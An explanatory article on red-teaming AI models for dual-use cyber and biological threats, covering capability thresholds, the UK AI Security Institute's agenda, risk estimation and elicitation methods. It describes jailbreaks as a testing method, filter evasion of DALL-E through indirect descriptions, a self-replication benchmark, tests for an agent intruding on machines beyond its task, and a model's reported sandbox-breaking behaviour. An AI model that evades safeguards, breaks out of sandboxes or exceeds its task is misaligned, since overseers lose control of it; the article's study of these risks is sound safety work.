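# Red-team research agendas for anticipating dual-use threats from AI

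## What does it mean to red-team an AI model for dual-use threats?

Red teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix its weaknesses. AI developers, government institutes and independent groups now red-team general-purpose AI models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some of this work looks for bias, offensive output or errors. Other work examines dual-use threats, which arise because the same skill in programming or biology that helps engineers and scientists might also help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Teams working on these threats try to learn how advanced such abilities are before attackers can use them, and what would prevent attackers from getting a model's help.

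### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The method also spread to computer security. By the 1970s, US agencies and their contractors were paying "tiger teams" to break into their own shared computers. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with the first security red teams, in the 1980s, made up of independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems and listed what needed repair. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards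 and Technology (NIST) likewise describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" to show defenders what a successful attack would do to them and which defences work.

An attack on a language model may involve only typing. In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON tested eight language models. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the older sense.

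A larger change is that a misused AI model harms third parties, whereas a conventional red team protects the organisation that hired it. The adversary may be a paying customer who uses the model as a tool and does not need to break into anything. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes several consequences. Testers need people who know the field where the harm would occur, such as virologists. They also cannot work out a model's abilities from its code, as they might with ordinary software, because models succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict and their inner workings are hard to interpret. A small code change often repairs a software flaw, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

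Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to remain a branch of cyber security, because attackers take the weakest route into a system, whether or not it runs through the AI. Others answer that cyber security's structure would constrain AI red teaming while the field is still young. Cyber security is clearly ahead on pre-engagement, the stage at which testers and the system's owner settle scope and rules. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 AI red-teaming papers with 69 from cyber security, and none of the AI papers reported this stage.

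The term "red teaming" is still loosely defined. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as organised testing to find weak points in an AI system, mostly by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this leaves open who should take part, with what resources, and what should happen to the findings. They examined six exercises and found little agreement on these questions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the government has since rescinded the order, so its definition no longer binds anyone. When a developer reports that experts "red-teamed" a model, a reader still has to find out what they tested and how.

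### Five terms

The vocabulary of dual-use testing is small. The examples below are simplified.

| Term | In cyber security | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Dual-use capability**: an ability that serves both legitimate work and serious harm | Finding software flaws, which a maintainer does to repair them and an intruder does to get in | Planning virology experiments, which vaccine research needs and a weapons effort would need too |
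| **Threat model**: a stated account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which step is hardest for them | A small criminal group wants to extort a hospital; it can send convincing emails, but nobody in it can move through a network unnoticed | A lone person with some university biology can find published papers but has no laboratory experience |
| **Uplift**: how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet | Novices get further into a practice network with a model than with a search engine | Novices complete more of a harmless laboratory procedure with a model than with a search engine |
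| **Safeguards**: measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help | The model refuses to attack a named company, and the developer closes the account of a user who keeps trying | A filter blocks questions about making a pathogen more dangerous and lets coursework through |
| **Capability threshold**: a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or restrict a model | Once a model can break into well-defended systems unaided, only vetted users will get its full abilities | Once a model gives novices substantial help towards a known weapon, the developer will add stricter filters |

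The threat model determines what a test result means. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend that every area of testing start from a question of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" If the lone person in the table already has the papers but lacks practical skill, a model that recites them perfectly helps him little, but one that can tell him why his procedure failed helps him more. Judging uplift also requires a baseline, because an alarming answer from a model may also be on the first page of a web search, in which case withholding it protects nobody.

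These abilities also have beneficial uses, so developers do not simply train them away. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes biologists who use Claude, the company's model, to speed up data analysis and automate parts of experimental design. Removing Claude's knowledge of biology would make it safer, but it would also make it useless to these biologists.

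Developers set thresholds so that they decide what to do before they know the test results and before a launch date adds pressure. Under an early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since rewritten, reaching the higher safety levels could require showing that red teamers were unable to elicit catastrophic risks. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay their release if it could not comply.

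### Three tests under one name

"Red teaming" covers tests of what a model can do, what it is inclined to do, and whether its safeguards hold. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates capability from propensity, a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, and counts resistance to malicious users as part of propensity. For misuse, it helps to test that resistance separately from propensity, because much of it may come from filters and account monitoring outside the model, which can work or fail regardless of what the model itself would do.

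Suppose a model has some skill at computer intrusion. To test its capability, a red team switches off its safeguards, gives it suitable tools, and has it attack a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. To test its inclination, the team gives it a routine maintenance job on the same network and watches whether it breaks into a neighbouring machine that nobody asked it to touch. To test its safeguards, the team poses as a malicious customer using the version meant for public release and tries jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

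Tests of a model's safeguards and tests of its dangerous abilities can produce any combination of results. If a public chatbot refuses all questions about pathogens, a tester learns that it refuses but not what information it could provide. A jailbreak that produces confident nonsense reveals a weak safeguard on a harmless model. Many of the exercises that made red teaming famous, including the one at DEF CON, mainly tested safeguards, so people are mistaken to cite them as evidence about dangerous abilities.

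The tests a red team can run depend on which version of the model it gets. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Testing early versions without safeguards can reveal abilities as they first appear, but these versions are awkward to use and may understate what the finished model can do. The released product has all its protections in place, including the detection of abusive accounts, but by then the public is already using it.

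Dual-use programmes tend to assess capability first. Shevlane and colleagues explain why with the rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misaligned behaviour. In a misuse case the human supplies the intent, so the model's tendency to behave well offers limited protection. Safeguards are also important, but how strong they need to be depends on the capabilities they restrict.

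### Anthropic's biology exercise

Anthropic had already run a large exercise with crowdworkers, members of the public paid by the task, and released 38,961 of their attacks as a dataset. Feffer and colleagues report that some of these testers, short of time, repeatedly went for whatever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce. Crowdworkers like these will not find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, because they lack the knowledge to ask the right questions or judge the answers.

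Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (26 July 2023) describes a different design, in which the company first wrote threat models with specialists in biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous biological agents. These set out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate a model must be, and how often, before its answers matter. Anthropic used this last criterion as the standard for the rest of the work. Causing harm usually takes many accurate pieces of information in sequence, so a single alarming answer proves little, and a model that is only occasionally right may mislead its user.

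Over six months, the specialists spent more than 150 hours with the model, or about four working weeks for one person, which is modest for such a serious question. They had to learn how to converse with the model and how to jailbreak it, while Anthropic's staff built quantitative tests alongside them. The specialists used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public product. Some safeguards presumably remained, because the need for jailbreaks suggests that the model still had some of its trained refusals.

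They found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, infrequently in most of the areas they studied but more often in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected that access to tools would make them more capable still. Anthropic concluded that, compared with internet access alone, a model without mitigations could speed up a malicious person's work and help them do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects small at the time but growing fast, and thought that serious risk might arrive within two to three years.

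The finding that models sometimes answered like experts rests on the direct judgement of people qualified to make it. The claim about speed compared with the internet is weaker. It was an informed opinion, since Anthropic reported no control group working with a search engine and published no scores. Outsiders could not check the other findings either. Feffer and colleagues included the exercise among their six cases and noted that the company withheld the specifics as too sensitive to share. That choice is defensible, since people might learn from the transcripts what the test was meant to guard, but it means readers have to rely on a developer's account of its own product.

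Anthropic also tested changes to training, which helped the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones and, in the company's words, "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs. It also added classifiers, separate programs that block text that looks dangerous, to its public model. Under Anthropic's threat model, an attacker would need to collect a chain of expert-level pieces of information. The classifiers were meant to make this harder, so they could still be useful even if they missed an occasional answer. Anthropic gave no figures for how much either measure achieved.

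Anthropic ended the project with more experiments to run than it had at the start, and it described the work as a research agenda. Its first priority was a comparison it had not yet made, measuring how much faster people get towards harm with a model than with a search engine. Other groups later ran trials of this kind. Anthropic also wanted to repeat the measurement on each new generation of models, including those that use tools or work with images. It wanted to turn the specialists' knowledge into automated tests, so that each new model would not need another 150 hours of testing. It wanted to prepare for models that nobody had tested, because it suspected that people could adapt even small, openly available models to give harmful biological help. It also called for impartial third parties to run national-security tests, and for a channel through which laboratories could share information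 about risks and remedies with one another and with governments. Anthropic thought the same approach would later work for other dangers, such as models that deceive their users.

Governments were also moving toward such testing. Five days before the publication, AI companies had committed at the White House to internal and external security testing of their systems, covering risks that included biosecurity and cybersecurity, and more companies joined later, according to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*. In November 2023 the United Kingdom founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, the first state body of its kind.

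### The cycle from question to mitigation

The biology exercise followed a cycle of choosing a question, testing, interpreting the results, mitigating and testing again. A team chooses its question from a threat model and from early signs of where a new model has improved. It tests with specialists, automated tasks or both. It then has to work out what a score or transcript implies about how the model changes what an attacker could do. Results are most easily misread at this stage, because a high score on an easy step calls for a different response than a low score on the hardest one. Mitigation may mean filters or further training. Shevlane and colleagues also include stronger measures, such as delaying a training run or not releasing the model.

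*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming against malicious uses five years before Anthropic's exercise, and listed as an open question whether there were ways to get people to act on the lessons of such exercises. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as a performance if nobody acts on the findings. They want an organisation to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix the problem, and verify that the fix has caused no new one.

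The second round of testing matters more for AI than for most software. Filters and training changes make misuse harder without removing the underlying ability, so testers have to attack those fixes too. Outside testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found that indirect visual descriptions got past the filter against sexual images, and Ahmad and colleagues report that the company strengthened the filter before release. Developers also update models and give them new tools, so earlier results may no longer apply. Repeated testing also shows how a developer's models are changing over time. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), which covers a year of testing across four model releases, reports models approaching and in some cases exceeding undergraduate skill in cyber security, and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but still places them below the company's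 thresholds for substantially increased risk.

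## Which threats and questions do the programmes put first?

A language model might help with many harmful projects, and specialists have limited time, so every programme has to choose what to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is a useful example because the institute explains its priorities and how it turns a concern about attackers into a test.

The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and problems that a government-backed research body is best placed to solve. The last criterion is unrelated to how dangerous a threat is, so a serious risk could rank low because someone else can study it better. But the institute has unusual partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the national security community, who know things about real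 attackers that a university laboratory would struggle to learn.

These grounds currently lead the institute to six domains:

- **Cyber misuse**: people using AI to support or carry out malicious activity on computer systems.
- **Dual-use science**: misuse of AI that is highly capable at scientific work.
- **Criminal misuse**: AI that helps with a range of other crimes.
- **Autonomous systems**: AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight, or misuse that escalates out of control.
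- **Societal resilience**: harms that emerge as many people use AI and it affects the economy and society.
- **Human influence**: AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

The institute expects the list to change and is also exploring ways to help combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The institute publishes its methods and plans for studying cyber misuse but withholds the details of its work on dual-use science. This is probably because an attacker could use a ranked list of the biological steps that most worry a government to choose which steps to work on. Outsiders can therefore examine the institute's reasoning about cyberattacks but not about biology, where they depend on developers' policies and independent research.

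### From a scenario to a test

In cyber security, the institute first works with government cyber experts to identify scenarios in which AI could contribute to significant harm, such as an attack on critical national infrastructure or an expansion of profitable cybercrime. Before building evaluations, it then works out which capabilities a model would need for each scenario and how much expertise a person would need to draw them out.

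A criminal group that wanted to shut down a water company would have to learn about the company's systems, find a weakness in them and build tools to exploit it. These steps correspond to three of the areas the institute tests, which it calls intelligence and reconnaissance, vulnerability research, and tool and malware development. The tasks in each area get harder until they require roughly the skill of a cyber security expert. The institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations by the time it published the agenda. It also has specialists work with models directly, because automated tests often fail to show the full extent of what a model can do.

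The last step goes from test results back to the scenario. The institute is developing frameworks that relate evaluation scores to real-world risk. A model that finds weaknesses well but cannot build the tools may leave the water company no worse off if the group cannot build them either, but the same result is alarming if the group already has someone who can.

Other domains need different tests. For autonomous systems, the institute breaks a worrying ability into smaller ones and maps how they depend on one another. It used this method to build a 50-task benchmark that tests whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. For criminal misuse, it has so far mainly tested whether models comply. It asked several models a large set of questions, such as how to embezzle from an employer without auditors noticing, and had another model grade each response as a refusal, an insubstantial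 answer or a substantial one. A high share of substantial answers points to weak refusals. The institute plans to measure uplift in studies with human participants.

### How developers define their thresholds

Developers also have to choose which threats to put first, and their capability thresholds show what they chose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

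Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out explicit criteria for choosing threats. OpenAI tracks a capability if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, if the harm would be new compared with what people could already do, and if it would be sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, so a serious threat can stay off the list because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Biological and chemical capabilities, cyber security and AI self-improvement met the criteria.

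Each of OpenAI's categories has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic relevant training enough help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by finding zero-days, flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about, and turning them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help.

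Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table gives their terms as of July 2026.

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the help** | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes |
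| **What the model does** | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replaces scarce expertise, so that the team need not recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| **Scale of harm** | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| **Point of comparison** | None specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

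Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 to follow more closely the threat it said it had in mind. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic regarded the change as a clarification. The practical difference is still considerable, because almost any capable research assistant gives such a team some help. Under the new wording, Anthropic has to judge whether the model can stand in for a particular kind of person whom the team cannot hire, which is a clearer question and probably a harder condition for a model to meet. The distinction already matters in practice, since Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

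Anthropic does not tie either threshold to a particular test score. Until 2024 it specified evaluations in advance, but it stopped because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and its best tests changed too often. Its staff now weigh all the evidence and argue for a conclusion. This makes sense while the tests are immature, but outsiders cannot easily predict or check the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later Anthropic model, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody could tell how much higher the results would have had to be to reach it.

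Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and restricts access to them, but it has not promised in the policy to act when those abilities reach a particular level.

For the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identified the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for each path. These sets became its "critical capability levels". The method resembles the UK institute's route from scenario to capability and has the same weakness, because the company sets no level for a path that nobody foresees. The company issued a new version in April 2026 and said it was adding "tracked capability levels" in some domains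 (Google DeepMind, 2025, web page later updated). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, lists the misuse risks in that version as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

If a company compares its new model with whatever is available today, including rival models, the measured uplift may shrink as capable models spread, even while the total danger grows. OpenAI avoids this by comparing with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic by comparing with the models of 2023. These fixed baselines make the comparison harder to run, since participants in a trial today cannot easily be limited to the internet as it was in 2021.

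Public authorities have also begun to shape these choices. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They must also look for other systemic risks, write scenarios for how each could cause harm, and run open-ended tests for unexpected capabilities. In its voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST asks developers to describe who might misuse a model and why, estimate how much damage each kind of misuse could do, and predict a model's dangerous capabilities before they build it.

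### Whose attack, and how much of it?

Programmes that agree on a threat can still test very different things, depending largely on whether they have a novice or an expert in mind. Novices matter because there are so many of them. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates that about 150,000 people have a PhD in laboratory biology and about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If a model gave laboratory skills to another 10 per cent of those graduates, about two million more people would have them. Experts matter because they are already closer to being able to cause the worst outcomes, so a model that removes their last obstacle may be more dangerous than one that takes many novices halfway. The two groups need different tests, because a model that explains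 basic technique could greatly improve a novice's chances without helping a specialist at all.

Programmes also have to decide whether to test single steps or a whole attack. Single steps take fewer resources to test, and failures are easier to diagnose, but an attacker has to complete every step. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model completes each one 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the whole attack succeeds only about 33 per cent of the time. If the attacker can retry failed steps unnoticed, it may succeed much more often. Tests of single steps cannot show which case is more realistic. This is one reason the AI Security Institute planned cyber ranges, where agents (AI systems that act through software tools) attempt sequences of tasks on simulated company networks and industrial control systems.

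Programmes also choose whether to test a model as an adviser to a person or as an agent acting by itself. In biology, somebody usually has to do the physical work, so much of the testing concerns advice, and the result depends on whether a person can follow it. In cyber security, a model with the right tools can carry out the steps itself, so the institute measures the least human input an agent needs to complete a task. A fall in that figure could let a criminal group run more attacks with the same staff, even if the hardest task the agent can complete stays the same.

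### Finding the step that costs most

All these choices concern which bottleneck AI might remove, meaning the step that takes attackers the most time, money or scarce skill. Suppose an intrusion takes a skilled person 100 hours, including five writing convincing emails and 60 moving through the victim's network. A model that writes the emails instantly would save 5 per cent of the attacker's time, while one that halves the work inside the network would save 30 per cent, even though its score on a test of network skills might be mediocre.

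In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the stages of a cyberattack that take the most resources and where AI might greatly reduce the resources needed. They started with more than 12,000 real-world attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff. From these they selected seven typical attack chains, each a sequence of stages from preparation to the attacker's final goal. After identifying the stages to prioritise, they wrote 50 test challenges covering different stages to indicate how much a model might reduce the resources needed for a real attack.

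The method corrects a bias in earlier testing toward what is easy to score, such as whether a model can exploit a known flaw. That bias led to neglect of stages like staying hidden after a break-in, where reducing the resources required might help an attacker more. Focusing on the resources an attack requires also helps defenders, because a stage that has just become easy is a sensible place to add protection.

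Its evidence, however, comes from past attempts, which show what attackers did with the models they had and leave out attackers whom nobody caught. A much better model might also make a new kind of attack practical instead of making a familiar one easier. Bottlenecks also change as models improve, so a team has to repeat the analysis. In the invented intrusion, once a model has done most of the work inside the network, the attacker spends the remaining hours on something else.

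Biology has bottlenecks too, but far fewer attacks to learn from. Righetti identifies three technical barriers that currently make it very unlikely that a lone attacker or very small group could cause an epidemic. The attacker would need to identify a suitable virus, have the laboratory skill to make it, and plan and carry out an attack without being stopped. He describes an AI capability that would lower each barrier, and calls the last two capabilities the "lab coach" and the "ops coach".

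### From a test result to an estimate of risk

Righetti's main aim is to find out what such a capability would mean for the risk of an attack. A developer might learn that its model helps one more graduate in ten to make a virus in a laboratory, and still have no idea whether the world has become slightly or greatly more dangerous. His method breaks the path from people to deaths into six quantities:

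1. How many people there are with a given level of training.
2. What share of them could make the virus in a laboratory.
3. What share would be caught or otherwise stopped.
4. What share would try in a given year.
5. How likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic.
6. How many people such an epidemic would kill.

As a simplified, hypothetical example, suppose that 10 people attempt an attack in some period and each has a 2 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2, or one every five such periods on average. If AI doubles the number of attempts to 20 and the chance of success to 4 per cent, the expected number rises fourfold to 0.8. A team that examined these two moderate-looking changes separately could miss their large combined effect.

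The example also shows how the method can mislead. If the true number of attempts at the start was one rather than 10, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.08. The risk still quadruples, but both figures are a tenth as large. An analyst may therefore have some confidence in how much AI multiplies a risk but very little in the size of the risk itself.

Righetti applied his six quantities to a future AI system that passes two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which the system enables an additional 10 per cent of science and technology graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is helping to produce attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. He assumed that developers and governments took no further precautions, and simulated his model over a range of input values. The table gives his central estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

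| | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance per year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises about elevenfold and the yearly chance of an epidemic about sevenfold. The chance of an epidemic rises less partly because most of the newly capable people have no biology PhD, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. He assumes the share who would be stopped stays the same, so the increase comes from wider laboratory skill and more attempts among people without a biology PhD. He values the additional expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, which he considers enough for "severe harm" under OpenAI's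 framework. He estimates 50,000 expected deaths a year if AI also helped attackers find suitable viruses.

Some of the inputs are much better known than others. Researchers can count graduates and run a trial to measure how many of them complete a laboratory task, but no trial can measure how many people would attempt mass murder with a virus. Righetti infers this from historical cases and comparisons with other rare events, and his figures are well below one person in a million per year. He estimates that an attack would have a 10 to 40 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people.

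Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, a sixfold increase close to Righetti's. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the reasoning, but all 11 had read the same report, so their estimates are not independent. Righetti also points out that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions with similar models.

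The estimate is most useful for finding out where people disagree. Someone who thinks the whole threat is exaggerated can use Righetti's online calculator to change the input that seems too high and see how much the result moves. The estimate is less useful for interpreting an ordinary test report. Righetti's scenario starts from a trial with human participants, while many tests produce a score on a set of questions, and inferring from that score how much more people could do adds another uncertain step. The estimate also covers only lone attackers and very small groups who engineer a virus. Righetti leaves anthrax and state weapons programmes to separate analyses.

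### Threats that nobody has listed

Modelling the listed threats carefully does not address threats missing from the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how well twelve developers' written policies deal with such gaps and with other parts of risk management. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

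Policies did slightly worse on identifying risks, with a median of 16 per cent. This part of the assessment covered how developers classify known risks, search for unknown ones through open-ended red teaming, and model how a risk leads to harm. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and did not define a process for detecting new threats. A red team that found an unlisted danger would often have no written procedure for adding it to the threat model. Every developer also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, a company could not use even a good estimate of the kind Righetti proposes to decide when to stop.

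The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Their standard also comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, which AI developers do not have. But the industry's youth does not fully explain the low scores. A company that matched the best of the twelve existing policies on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

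Anthropic's current policy, which is newer than this assessment, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic decides which catastrophic threats to assess, so outsiders can question which threats it includes and which it leaves out. The policy still does not specify what kind of red-team finding would require the company to add a threat.

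## How do testers find the most a model can do?

Once a programme has chosen a threat, it has to find out how much a model could help with it. Testers who only ask the public version a few questions usually underestimate this. A casual tester gives up if the model refuses or a filter blocks the question, whereas a determined attacker can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking parts, connect the model to software tools and keep trying for weeks. The tester may also know too little about the subject to ask a useful follow-up question.

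With some products, the answer may not come from the model under test. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in cyber security and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Claude Mythos. When Fable blocks a request in either field, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Independent testers had already struggled with this arrangement in Fable 5. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, users of Anthropic's coding tool had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, while most evaluators connected directly and got refusals. These evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or let the older model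 try, but neither choice measured what the newer model could do.

Elicitation means finding the most a model can do. Its methods range from question sets that a computer can mark to studies that need dozens of specialists, and most programmes combine several.

### Question sets and expert probing

Automated question sets are the cheapest method, and testers can run the same set on every new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's most capable model that September, includes a set of 156 questions about 52 laboratory procedures. Each question describes an experiment that went wrong and asks for the cause. PhD scientists wrote the procedures from their own work and altered any that came from publications, so that a model could not look up the answers.

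Such sets reveal gaps in knowledge and reasoning, and make it easy to compare models. They don't measure what a model might achieve over a long exchange with somebody who knows what to ask. They also stop being informative once models score near the top, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four it uses for its High threshold in biology.

Refusals can also make a model's score understate its ability. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the expert mark of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong, so its real ability lies between the two figures. OpenAI uses the higher one, which is the cautious choice when deciding whether to add safeguards.

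Expert probing costs more because it needs skilled people for each model. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to look for abilities beyond what its automated cyber tests can show. Its teams combine cyber security and AI specialists, and they probe models before and after release. This mix makes sense because a security expert can recognise a half-right idea worth pursuing, and an AI specialist knows how to get the model to pursue it.

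The teams look for the least human input an AI agent needs to complete a task. If an agent stalls halfway through a practice intrusion, an automated test records a failure. But an expert may find that a single hint lets the agent finish, which means a moderately skilled attacker could probably get it to finish too. The teams also probe the model without a fixed task, following whatever looks promising, to find the upper limit of its abilities. The institute reports that this open-ended probing better simulates how a sophisticated attacker would use a model.

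The results of probing depend on who takes part and how long they have, and another team may not be able to reproduce them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have done anything with it. Reports of these exercises also rarely compare the model's help with what the same person could have found through an ordinary web search.

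### Agents, safeguards-off versions and human baselines

A model may look much weaker when it only answers questions than when it works as an agent with tools and a large budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A team at the AI Security Institute works on building better agents. It tries automated searches for better prompts, specialised tools for examining software, different ways of organising the agent's work, and further training of the model. The team has to adapt these techniques quickly to each new model because testing before release has a deadline.

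The length of a test can change its result. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, with access to the internet and up to 64 subordinate agents. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the version people use, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the protected version. A purely automated test might have stopped at the first success and overstated what the model had done.

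Even tests run on a generous budget show only the minimum a model can do, since a longer run or a better tool might reveal more. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound.

Testers also test models with safeguards off, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. Developers make "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse, and turn off the filters around them. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested one such version of Astra before release. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test this way. With open-weight models, testers may go further and train the model on harmful tasks, as an attacker could.

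A helpful-only version is also a slightly different model, and it can perform worse than the ordinary one. In a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, where 1 is a perfect score. In a test about how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. It is therefore safer to test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did in reporting the protein test.

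All these methods produce scores that are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do, because a high score may only mean that the test was easy, and a low one that it was hard. For the questions about failed experiments, OpenAI had 12 experts with PhDs take the test and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36 per cent, as the baseline. Astra scored 48 per cent. But with only 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the top two or three scores, so a different dozen could have produced a considerably different baseline. On another set of questions, about errors in published procedures, the baseline from 19 PhD scientists was 54 per cent, and Astra fell short of it even with its refusals counted as correct.

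Human baselines are expensive because qualified people are scarce. For its newest biology tests, OpenAI set provisional marks by other means, including a survey of 14 outside experts. A baseline compares a model with people, but it does not measure how much better people do with the model's help, which requires a randomised trial.

### Why biology relies on proxy tasks

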